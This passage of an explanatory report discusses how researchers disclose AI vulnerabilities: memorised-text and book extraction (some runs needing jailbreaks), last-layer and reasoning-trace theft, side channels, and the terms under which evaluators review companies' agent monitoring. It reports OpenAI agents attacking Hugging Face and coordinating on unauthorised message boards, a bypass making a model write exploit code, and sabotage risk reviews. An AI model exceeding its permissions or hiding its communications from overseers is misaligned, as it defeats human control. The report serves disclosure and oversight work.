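| | Training data, 2023 | Last layer, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The team found the flaw by accident and reported it afterwards | OpenAI approved the extraction in advance |
| Who was told | OpenAI and the makers of the open models in the study | All services known to be vulnerable, and several others |
| What the authors withheld or destroyed | Very little | Two widths withheld, attack data deleted |
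| Whether a fix existed | For the exploit but not for the memorisation | Yes, at some cost in features or efficiency |
| What publication added | An explanation of a trick already in circulation, and evidence that standard tests missed it | Proof that ordinary interface features can leak part of a model |
| What users knew before publication | The trick was public, but its significance was not | Probably nothing, though their own data was not at risk |

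Asking permission worked well for the stolen layer because the team knew what it wanted to take and from whom. Asking led to confirmation from OpenAI, but it limited the study to models whose owner agreed. Nasr's team discovered the training data extraction by accident, so it could hardly have asked permission beforehand, though it could have asked before collecting 10,000 passages.

The redactions only partly matched the hazards. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for a stolen last layer, yet they deleted their data and withheld two numbers. The earlier team published 100 passages of memorised text. Ownership may explain this difference better than hazard does. The layer was OpenAI's secret, and the company could ask the researchers to protect it. Most of the people and organisations whose text came out of ChatGPT didn't know about the project, so they couldn't ask for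 protection.

Silence during the embargo also mattered more for the training data than for the stolen layer. Nasr and colleagues warn companies not to use language models for privacy-sensitive applications without extreme safeguards. A hospital planning in September 2023 to train a chatbot on patient records would have wanted that warning immediately. The team could have published a general statement that chatbot training can hide memorised text from standard tests, without naming ChatGPT or describing the exploit. This would have carried some risk, because the trick was already public and a reader might have linked it to the statement, but the warning was useful even to people who had never used ChatGPT.

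### Whole books from commercial models

By 2025, researchers were extracting much longer texts. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order. For the first Harry Potter book, these were the largest shares they recovered:

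| Model | Share of the book | Jailbreak needed to start | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | About $120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

These are selected results, and most of the experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each model, so they warn against using the figures to rank the companies. As a check, they tried a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it.

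The team notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September 2025 and said they would wait 90 days. The paper records acknowledgements from the first three but none from xAI. In late November, the team noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat product, though companies retire old models for many reasons. The procedure still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended, but the team published anyway.

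That choice was defensible because the developers had already had time to respond and the remaining danger was mild. There are easier ways to pirate a novel than spending $120 to extract it from a chatbot. Ahmed and colleagues also limited what they released, publishing full comparisons only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are out of copyright, and short excerpts from the protected books.

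*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence that a block leaves memorised text in place. The researchers used fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples, to teach GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose. After fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels, the models reproduced text from books by more than 30 other authors. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had a similar effect, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories had very little. The Woolf result suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text it memorised long before.

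Liu and colleagues reached the headline figure of up to 85–90% of a book by counting any matching run of five or more words and pooling 100 attempts for each excerpt, so it needs careful interpretation. When they trained on one author and tested on others, about three-quarters of the matched words were in runs of fewer than ten words. The strongest cases don't depend on short runs. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in runs of 50 words or more, whereas before fine-tuning it had produced no run longer than 26 words from any of the 81 test books.

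The three models also tended to memorise the same parts of the same books, which suggests shared training data. A finder who reports such a result to one developer should therefore assume that the other developers have the same problem. Developers may also dispute that it is a flaw. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from, and Google made a similar claim.

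### How vendors have responded to newer leaks

Research on stealing layers has advanced mostly in theory. Carlini and colleagues had shown that the unknown coordinates could be narrowed down further, because many models adjust their hidden vectors to lie on a sphere. In the toy case, that would reduce the unknown part of W from four numbers to one. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) finds that the shape of the outputs can also reveal a bottleneck just below the last layer, though this is still far from copying a whole model.

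The theft of reasoning traces is a more practical development. These traces are the text a model writes before it answers, and companies usually hide them. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), a researcher, Green, reported the original weakness in May 2026, but the providers did not accept that it had any security implications. The later team sent them full technical details and evidence that published traces contained private data. All the providers acknowledged that report, and the attack then stopped working. The different responses suggest that a finder whose report is dismissed should try again with evidence of actual harm, although the providers may already have been working on a fix.

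Providers that receive the same report can respond very differently. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel attack, which infers secrets from by-products of a service, such as the timing of its messages, rather than its answers. The researchers notified 28 providers in June 2025 and published in November. By then, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had fixed the problem. Others declined to fix it, for various reasons, and several never replied despite repeated messages. With that many recipients, a fixed publication date is the only workable rule.

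Companies also change their disclosure terms. Most vendors that mention model extraction accept reports of it, but Piao and colleagues counted 205 changes to the AI-related parts of 48 vendors' policies. A researcher who relies on a promise in one of these policies should save a dated copy before testing.

### Notifying the people whose data or work is affected

All these researchers notified developers, and some also notified the platforms that host datasets. Their disclosure statements do not mention contacting the people whose details or books the models reproduced. Coordinated disclosure was designed to notify whoever can fix a flaw, and a person whose telephone number is inside a model can't fix the model. But that person may be able to limit the harm, and may have legal rights that the developer would prefer not to tell them about.

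The case for notifying owners is strongest for passwords and other credentials, because owners can change them in minutes. The reasoning-trace team found 182 credentials and 367 items of personal information in public datasets. They deleted each item as soon as they had classified and counted it, so they couldn't leak it, but they also couldn't warn its owner. Instead, they told the dataset platforms and model providers, so that those companies could reduce the risk to the people affected. Before deleting such material, a team could also tell the platform where each item is in the dataset, so that the platform could remove it and contact the uploader.

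Extracted contact details are harder to handle. Nasr's team would have had to use them to write to dozens of strangers about a flaw that was still under embargo. Some would have been alarmed without being able to do much, and some might have told a journalist. The details were also already on the web, which is how the team verified them. Even so, someone may have taken down an old web page and assumed that the information was gone. A developer could let people ask whether a model emits their details and have those details blocked, and the finder could request this in the report.

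Sometimes an organisation already knows the people concerned. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) identified some participants in a set of interviews that Anthropic had published. Its author reported this to Anthropic's privacy team and the dataset's maintainers, and withheld the identities, the tools and the detailed prompts. Anthropic was better placed than a stranger to contact the participants. When a finder leaves it to a company to notify people, it makes sense to ask for written confirmation that the company has done so.

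Copyright holders may face the developer in court. Ahmed and colleagues note that in two American cases, against Anthropic and Meta, the judges found that the plaintiffs had not brought convincing evidence that the models could reproduce their books. A German court has ruled in a case against OpenAI that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy, though OpenAI is appealing. A private report of successful extraction therefore gives the developer up to 90 days' notice of evidence that copyright holders might want to use. The developer may also block the method during that time, which would prevent copyright holders from repeating the test.

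Researchers have good reasons not to tell copyright holders at the same time as the developer. Books3, one collection of pirated books that AI companies have used, contains more than 190,000 titles, so telling every rights holder would amount to publication. Telling only an authors' organisation would be more practical, but one that is suing the developer can hardly be expected to keep the evidence secret. Developers might also stop cooperating with researchers who pass their findings to opposing lawyers.

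A workable compromise is to preserve the evidence and keep the embargo short. Researchers can store dated copies of the outputs securely, publish a hash of them on the day they notify the developer, and tell the developer that they will name the affected works when the embargo ends. Ahmed and colleagues listed the books they tested and how much of each they recovered, so an author or publisher could look up a title. Reciting a novel doesn't endanger anyone's safety, so 30 days would probably be long enough for the developer to add a filter, and authors would find out two months sooner whether their books were affected.

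## Publishing about a company that controls the access

An outsider needs OpenAI's permission to study how well it monitors its unreleased agents, whereas anyone with an account and $200 could have extracted training data from ChatGPT. An evaluator who needs permission depends on the company for the model, the records and often office space, and has to accept terms before learning what there is to find. Those terms can limit what the public learns long before anyone considers whether a finding is hazardous.

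### Contract terms that affect the report

Six terms matter most to someone reading the evaluator's report.

| Term | What it covers | A version that weakens the report |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Whether the company can block publication | The company must approve the whole text |
| Redaction | What the company can remove, and whether the evaluator may say so | The company can remove anything that isn't already public |
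| Notice | How long the company has to check a draft | The company can delay publication by not replying |
| Withdrawal | Whether the company can leave, and what the public learns if it does | The company can leave without anyone knowing it took part |
| Payment | Who pays for the evaluator's time and computing | The fee, or the promise of future work, depends on the result |
| Scope | Which models, dates and questions the evaluator may examine | The company excludes the period when the trouble began |

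A company's right to remove any non-public fact from a draft can work almost like a veto if nearly every fact in the draft is non-public. A narrow evaluation scope is harder for readers to notice than a redaction, because an evaluator can't mark a passage as redacted if it never saw the evidence.

### From approval to notice

OpenAI reviewed METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had redacted: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI. He said none of the redactions affected the report's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a report METR did not intend as formal oversight.

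METR's review of OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, had similar terms. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI also limited the review to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR disclosed that it made one material edit at OpenAI's request, removing a comparison between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential.

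That edit was unrelated to hazard. The comparison concerned METR's request for clear criteria for rating a model as high-risk, a request METR thought OpenAI had only partly met. Readers therefore lost evidence on a point where METR and OpenAI disagreed, although METR did tell them about the edit.

A broader study in 2026 had better terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then published its own report in May without needing anyone's approval. It had sent the companies a draft a week earlier as a courtesy and made minor edits after reading their comments.

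In return, each company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. It could also leave silently at any time before it approved the use of that information, so the published report could look the same even if a fifth company had joined and then left. METR marked redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that companies removed some interesting supporting details without readers being told.

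METR says that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this influenced its decisions to offer the silent exit and to contest relatively few redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Dropping weak, marginal claims is ordinary editing, but avoiding comparisons withholds information that a legislator or customer might reasonably want, such as which of the four companies monitors its agents least well. METR stands by its conclusions but says that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

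### The terms of the Hugging Face inquiry

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents. They set out the terms of the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI agreed that they could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information.

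They had to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour, including one that OpenAI had added. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its plans to prevent a repeat, and how training had produced the behaviour. It covered the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI had said publicly that its agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July, but the agreement covered neither.

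The team planned to spend two days on site. After the team reported gaps in the data, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents' work, compared with about 285 at first. OpenAI paid no fee, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. The team could request data from OpenAI's systems but not retrieve it directly, and the data it received lacked a small part of the agents' activity.

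The team's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the team paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. The team also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after receiving OpenAI's comments. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew their work might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Like METR in May, they stand by their conclusions.

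### What a redaction summary statement can tell readers

METR's May report and the August report both open with a statement summarizing their redactions. According to the August statement, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions", except where the text notes otherwise.

This statement is useful because it comes from people who have seen the missing material. Without it, readers would have to guess whether a redaction hid a trade secret or the main finding. But it doesn't rule out important redactions by OpenAI, since the text may describe those separately.

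A clean statement also applies only to the evaluator's conclusions. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a company's monitoring would miss a skilled attacker, and the company removes a paragraph saying that the monitoring was off for two weeks in June. If the other evidence still supports the conclusion, the evaluator can truthfully publish a clean statement, even though the company's customers would have wanted to read that paragraph.

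The statement also cannot cover anything the evaluator never saw. In August this included everything outside the agreed scope and whatever the team might have learned by querying the main model involved. The statement did not cover OpenAI's own report on the attack, which was published the same day and which the team had not seen in advance.

Evaluators could make these statements more informative by publishing the number of redactions and the reason for each, much like the public log Navaie proposes for review committees. It would also help if someone who had not negotiated with the company judged whether the redactions mattered.

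A company may agree to less than that. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. This work overlapped with the Hugging Face inquiry, in which the same evaluators worked with OpenAI under different terms.

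Secrecy can also limit review within the evaluator's own organisation. After its March test of Anthropic's monitoring, METR (2026) gave Anthropic the full 26-page report and shared a redacted version with only some METR staff. This protects details an attacker could use, but it means fewer colleagues can notice a mistake.

### Whether the August inquiry was independent

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the August team initially had only two days on site and delegated much of its analysis to AI agents, which the team admitted were less reliable than human researchers. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the team's own report confirms both the short visit and the reliance on agents. Both are reasons to doubt how thorough the inquiry was, and more time and staff would have helped.

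OpenAI also had considerable control over the inquiry. It chose the dates and could remove almost any fact it had not already published. Mother Jones argues that an investigation is not truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what it covers. That objection was to a later OpenAI programme, but it applies equally well here. The team arguably should have refused to continue unless it could examine the message boards that agents had used since May. A threat to withdraw publicly might have won it a wider scope or ended the inquiry.

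The usual defense of voluntary access is that it is better than none, and this case gives that some support. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's account omitted the prompt given to the agents and the examples of their messages that staff had shown at a conference. Wijk and colleagues published excerpts from both the messages and the agents' reasoning, and obtained most of their transcripts by objecting to the first set. The public would have known less if Wijk and colleagues had refused OpenAI's terms.

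That is a good argument for doing the inquiry, but not for accepting every restriction. OpenAI asked for the analysis after a very public failure, so the evaluators may have had more bargaining power than usual. Limited access can also do harm if people assume that an "independent investigation" has checked the company's safeguards. Wijk and colleagues reduced that danger by describing in detail what they did not examine.

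### Outside review of a company's own redactions

A company can also write its own risk report and let an outsider read the full text before it publishes a redacted version. METR was the outside reader for Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) judged the redactions on four criteria, including their general nature and scope and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. It also published two dated versions of its review, with an appendix on how they differ.

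METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that METR had seen five passages that were left out of the public version of another Anthropic report, from February 2026. Anthropic also gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. The questions matter because seeing redacted passages does not reveal an awkward fact that a company left out of the original report.

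Such reviews work best if most of the case is public. In its first review of this kind, METR (2025) found that the public version contained much of the evidence Anthropic cited. Anthropic privately told METR, among other things, how much computing power had increased between models. This helped METR check Anthropic's claim that the new models were similar to earlier ones, without revealing the figure to competitors.

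California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also limits redactions in the safety documents that developers of the most powerful models must publish. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as they can without revealing what they are protecting, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

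Keeping the original gives the state attorney general something to examine if a company later appears to have hidden a bad result by calling it a trade secret. But the law does not require an outsider to do what METR did and compare the two versions before publication. Its redaction rules apply only to documents that developers publish under it, so they do not control what a company removes from an evaluator's report.

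### The proposal for embedded assessments

Charnock and colleagues propose contract terms for evaluators who work inside a company. The company would grant requests for further information by default and give the evaluator a specific reason for any refusal. Evaluators would keep editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and avoid significant commercial ties to the company or payments linked to their findings. The contract would include a safe harbour for testing within the agreed scope.

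After each report, the company would state publicly which recommendations it intends to adopt, by when, and why it rejects any others. A named senior employee would be responsible for the response, and serious or unresolved problems would go to the board. Without an arrangement like this, a company could let a critical report be published and then ignore it.

The proposal's narrow redaction right resembles one that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested. He would let a company remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. "Commercially sensitive" could be a very broad category, since evidence of weak safeguards could lose a company customers. The contract should therefore specify which kinds of commercial information the company may remove, such as a model's architecture, and let the evaluator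 publicly dispute a redaction.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a company block the findings if it disclosed the assessment's purpose and dates. This would be better than the silent exit in METR's pilot, because readers would know that an assessment took place. But a company could still use the clause when the findings were worst. They conclude that evaluators need a guarantee that developers cannot block publication.

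### How far the companies have kept their promises

Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September 2026. Anthropic announced its terms with METR in October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the work but argued that it did not meet Altman's promise. The terms for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo at OpenAI make the difference clear.

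| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Laptops, office space and internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, except in specified categories such as customer data | OpenAI approves contacts in advance, and Apollo must involve it before substantive talks with anyone else |
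| Redaction | Only in narrow, predefined categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding because it is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | What kind of material they removed and whether they were justified | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but some important facts, such as a manager ignoring a warning, may exist only in employees' memories. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason to refuse less often.

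The other agreements are narrower. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, which OpenAI acknowledges is less than METR proposed. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work resembles consulting more than public oversight. According to thezvi, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

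In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that no assessor had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Reading them would be one of the easier ways to learn what employees are worried about.

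Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its promise, although a contract is only evidence of what METR may publish. A better test will be how Anthropic reacts when METR wants to publish something embarrassing. Anthropic has not given the same terms to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that does narrower reviews and still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, as another embedded evaluator is harder to defend. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. According to The Decoder, Anthropic itself has proposed a law requiring at least one evaluator with no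 financial ties to the developer, along with a system for assigning evaluators so that companies can't choose the most lenient one. Accenture would not meet the requirement of having no financial ties, though an evaluator with its own funding could.

Employees also have to feel free to talk to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions.

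SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a person inside the company with power to act, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

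Outside evaluators are not on that list of recipients, and they are not the company's employees. Charnock and colleagues therefore want assessment agreements to preserve evaluators' whistleblowing rights and protect them from retaliation by either the company or their own employer. In these agreements, the company could also promise not to punish its staff for answering an evaluator's questions in good faith.

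## Legal powers to classify or restrict a private finding

Evaluators who sign a company's terms agree to limits on what they can publish, but a state may also restrict people who have signed no agreement. The United States can rarely stop private researchers from publishing their own findings, and the main exception is information about nuclear weapons. It has more power over researchers who accept federal funding, have access to classified information or apply for a patent.

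| Power | What triggers it | Whom it binds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | An authorised official decides that disclosure could damage national security | Mainly people with security clearances or government contracts | The government must own, produce or control the information |
| Atomic Energy Act | The information concerns nuclear weapons or nuclear material | Anyone | It doesn't cover information the government has declassified |
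| Invention Secrecy Act | Someone applies for a patent | The applicant and others who know of the order | It doesn't apply if nobody files an application |
| Export controls | Someone sends controlled technology abroad or releases it to a foreign national | Anyone subject to US law | Published information and fundamental research are exempt |
| Funding conditions | An institution accepts public money | The institution and its researchers | The usual penalty is losing the money |

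### Information the government controls

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, produced it or controls it. They must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause. They may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, or classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security.

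If a graduate student finds a jailbreak with her own account, the finding is unclassified, however alarming it is. Emailing it to an agency shouldn't by itself give the agency control over her copy. This may change if she worked under a government contract or used secret material.

People with security clearances often agree to submit their writing for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it. The government didn't claim that the book contained classified information, but it still took his profits.

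Intelligence agencies may want to exploit a security flaw before anyone repairs it. Since 2017, the US government has had a published policy for deciding whether to tell vendors about flaws it knows of. The policy doesn't bind a private finder, who can tell the vendor and publish. If she sells the flaw to an agency, however, the contract will probably require her to keep it secret.

### Nuclear information and the Progressive case

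Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The definition doesn't mention who produced the information, so the government reads it as covering private work based entirely on public sources. Someone who discloses Restricted Data with reason to believe it will harm the United States or help a foreign country can face up to ten years in prison. The government can also ask a court to stop publication.

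In 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the Department of Energy to check the accuracy of an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance, had written it using public documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He wanted to show that official secrecy was preventing public debate about the weapons. The department replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to rewrite the sensitive parts, but the magazine refused.

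Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked the article on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction later that month. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide to building a hydrogen bomb, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that mistakenly refusing the injunction might contribute to nuclear war, though he accepted that granting it by mistake would damage free speech.

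The government's case then weakened. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found similar information in reports that a declassification error had put on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. Charles Hansen, a programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described much of the same design in a letter to a senator. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September, and the government abandoned the case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

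*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court might have decided whether the born-secret rule violates the First Amendment if the government hadn't dropped the case. The question is still unsettled. The case shows that a court may block a publication for months while it considers uncertain evidence of harm, and that an injunction against one author achieves little when others can work out the same thing.

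The government would find it harder to block publication of findings unrelated to nuclear weapons. The First Amendment strongly disfavours prior restraint, which means stopping speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court allowed narrow exceptions, such as for the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers because the government had not met its heavy burden of justification. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), Judge Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers case partly because those documents were historical and no statute specifically authorised an injunction against them. The government would also lack a specific statute if it tried to suppress a jailbreak.

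### Testing models for nuclear knowledge

When an AI company tests its own model for nuclear-weapon knowledge, the model's correct answers may be Restricted Data, but the staff can't tell which answers are correct unless they have access to secret information.

Anthropic leaves these tests to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The two have worked together since 2024. According to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the agency gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance, and the company doesn't publish the results. They have also developed a classifier that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests.

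This arrangement protects weapon designs, but it leaves the public with almost no evidence about how much help the models give. The NNSA could publish an attestation like those STREAM recommends, including a statement of whether the model gave more help than public sources do. That shouldn't require revealing a weapon design.

An independent researcher who gets apparent bomb-design information from a chatbot should stop testing and secure the transcript. The text may be unsafe to share even though a public chatbot produced it. Her first message to the developer or the Department of Energy should leave out the information. She also needs to consult a lawyer before publishing even a redacted transcript.

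### Secrecy orders and the review of cryptography papers

Under the Invention Secrecy Act, the US patent office shows certain applications to defence agencies. If an agency thinks disclosure would harm national security, the office must order the applicant to keep the invention secret. An order normally lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it, and applicants can claim compensation for losses it causes. Anyone who breaks an order can be imprisoned for up to two years. A company might patent a new safety classifier, but few researchers would try to patent a test result or a jailbreak.

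Secrecy orders contributed to a dispute over cryptography in the late 1970s. In 1977, an employee of the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned an engineering society that publishing cryptography papers could violate export law. The following year, George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee received a secrecy order for an encryption device. The government withdrew the order within months, after protests.

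The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement with academics. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes, and an advisory committee could review disputes, but authors would remain free to publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that the restrictions would damage research without a demonstrated need.

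Some researchers cooperated, but the review never became compulsory and lost importance as cryptography grew into an ordinary academic field. In 1989, Xerox agreed to an NSA request not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Other people already had copies, and the activist John Gilmore posted one online.

The voluntary system was much less damaging than routine secrecy orders would have been, because an author who disagreed could still publish. But the NSA was a poor choice of reviewer, because strong encryption makes its intelligence work harder, which gave it a motive to object to papers that would benefit the public. The same conflict of interest would arise if the NSA reviewed papers on security flaws found by AI models.

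### Export rules for research

US export rules count some disclosures inside the country as exports, called "deemed exports". If a university gives controlled technology to a foreign student in Boston, the law may treat this as sending it to the student's home country.

Published information is exempt, including manuscripts that authors submit to journals for publication. The results of fundamental research are also exempt, which means research in science, engineering or mathematics that people ordinarily publish and share widely. The exemption doesn't apply if the researchers have accepted restrictions on publication for proprietary or national security reasons.

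If research involves controlled technology, an indefinite non-disclosure agreement with an AI company could mean that the researchers need a licence to share their work with a foreign colleague. A short review to check for the company's own secrets normally would not have this effect. Much AI safety research involves no controlled technology, but it makes sense to check before signing.

The courts have never fully settled how far export rules can restrict publication. In 1999, a federal appeals panel held that licensing rules for encryption source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint on the mathematician Daniel Bernstein. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules.

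### Biological research with public funding

A funder can impose conditions that the government couldn't impose on everyone. US rules from 2014 required institutions to identify dual-use research on certain dangerous pathogens and agree on a plan to reduce its risks, which could cover how to communicate the results. The rules could apply to a privately funded project if the institution received federal money for other life-science work.

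In May 2025, an executive order directed the White House science office to revise or replace a 2024 policy on dual-use research and called for tougher grant terms. Institutions that break the terms can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. This gives universities a strong reason to comply, but it doesn't make a private result classified.

If a team with a federal grant finds that a model helps novices grow a virus, the team should read the grant's terms and tell its institution's review body before sharing a draft. Those conditions probably don't apply to a nonprofit without public money that obtains the same result using harmless materials. The nonprofit may still need to redact its findings carefully, but that is mainly its own decision.

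### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government can also restrict the model instead of the research. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times (2026), the letter required a licence for any export of the models and for access by any "foreign person" anywhere, including foreign nationals inside the United States, even those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relays Bloomberg's report on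 the letter.

The government published neither the order nor its reasons, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The public learned what the letter required from Anthropic's statement and from Bloomberg, which published the letter four days later. Anthropic also received few details. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports the company's claim that officials had described a single, limited bypass, and only verbally.

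Amazon researchers had found the bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested on the exploit, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

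Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor, but some outsiders agreed that it was. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and said they involved prompts for defensive work. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, led an open letter asking the government to lift the order. The letter had more than 40 signatories within two days, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The signatories argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, since other leading models had the same problem.

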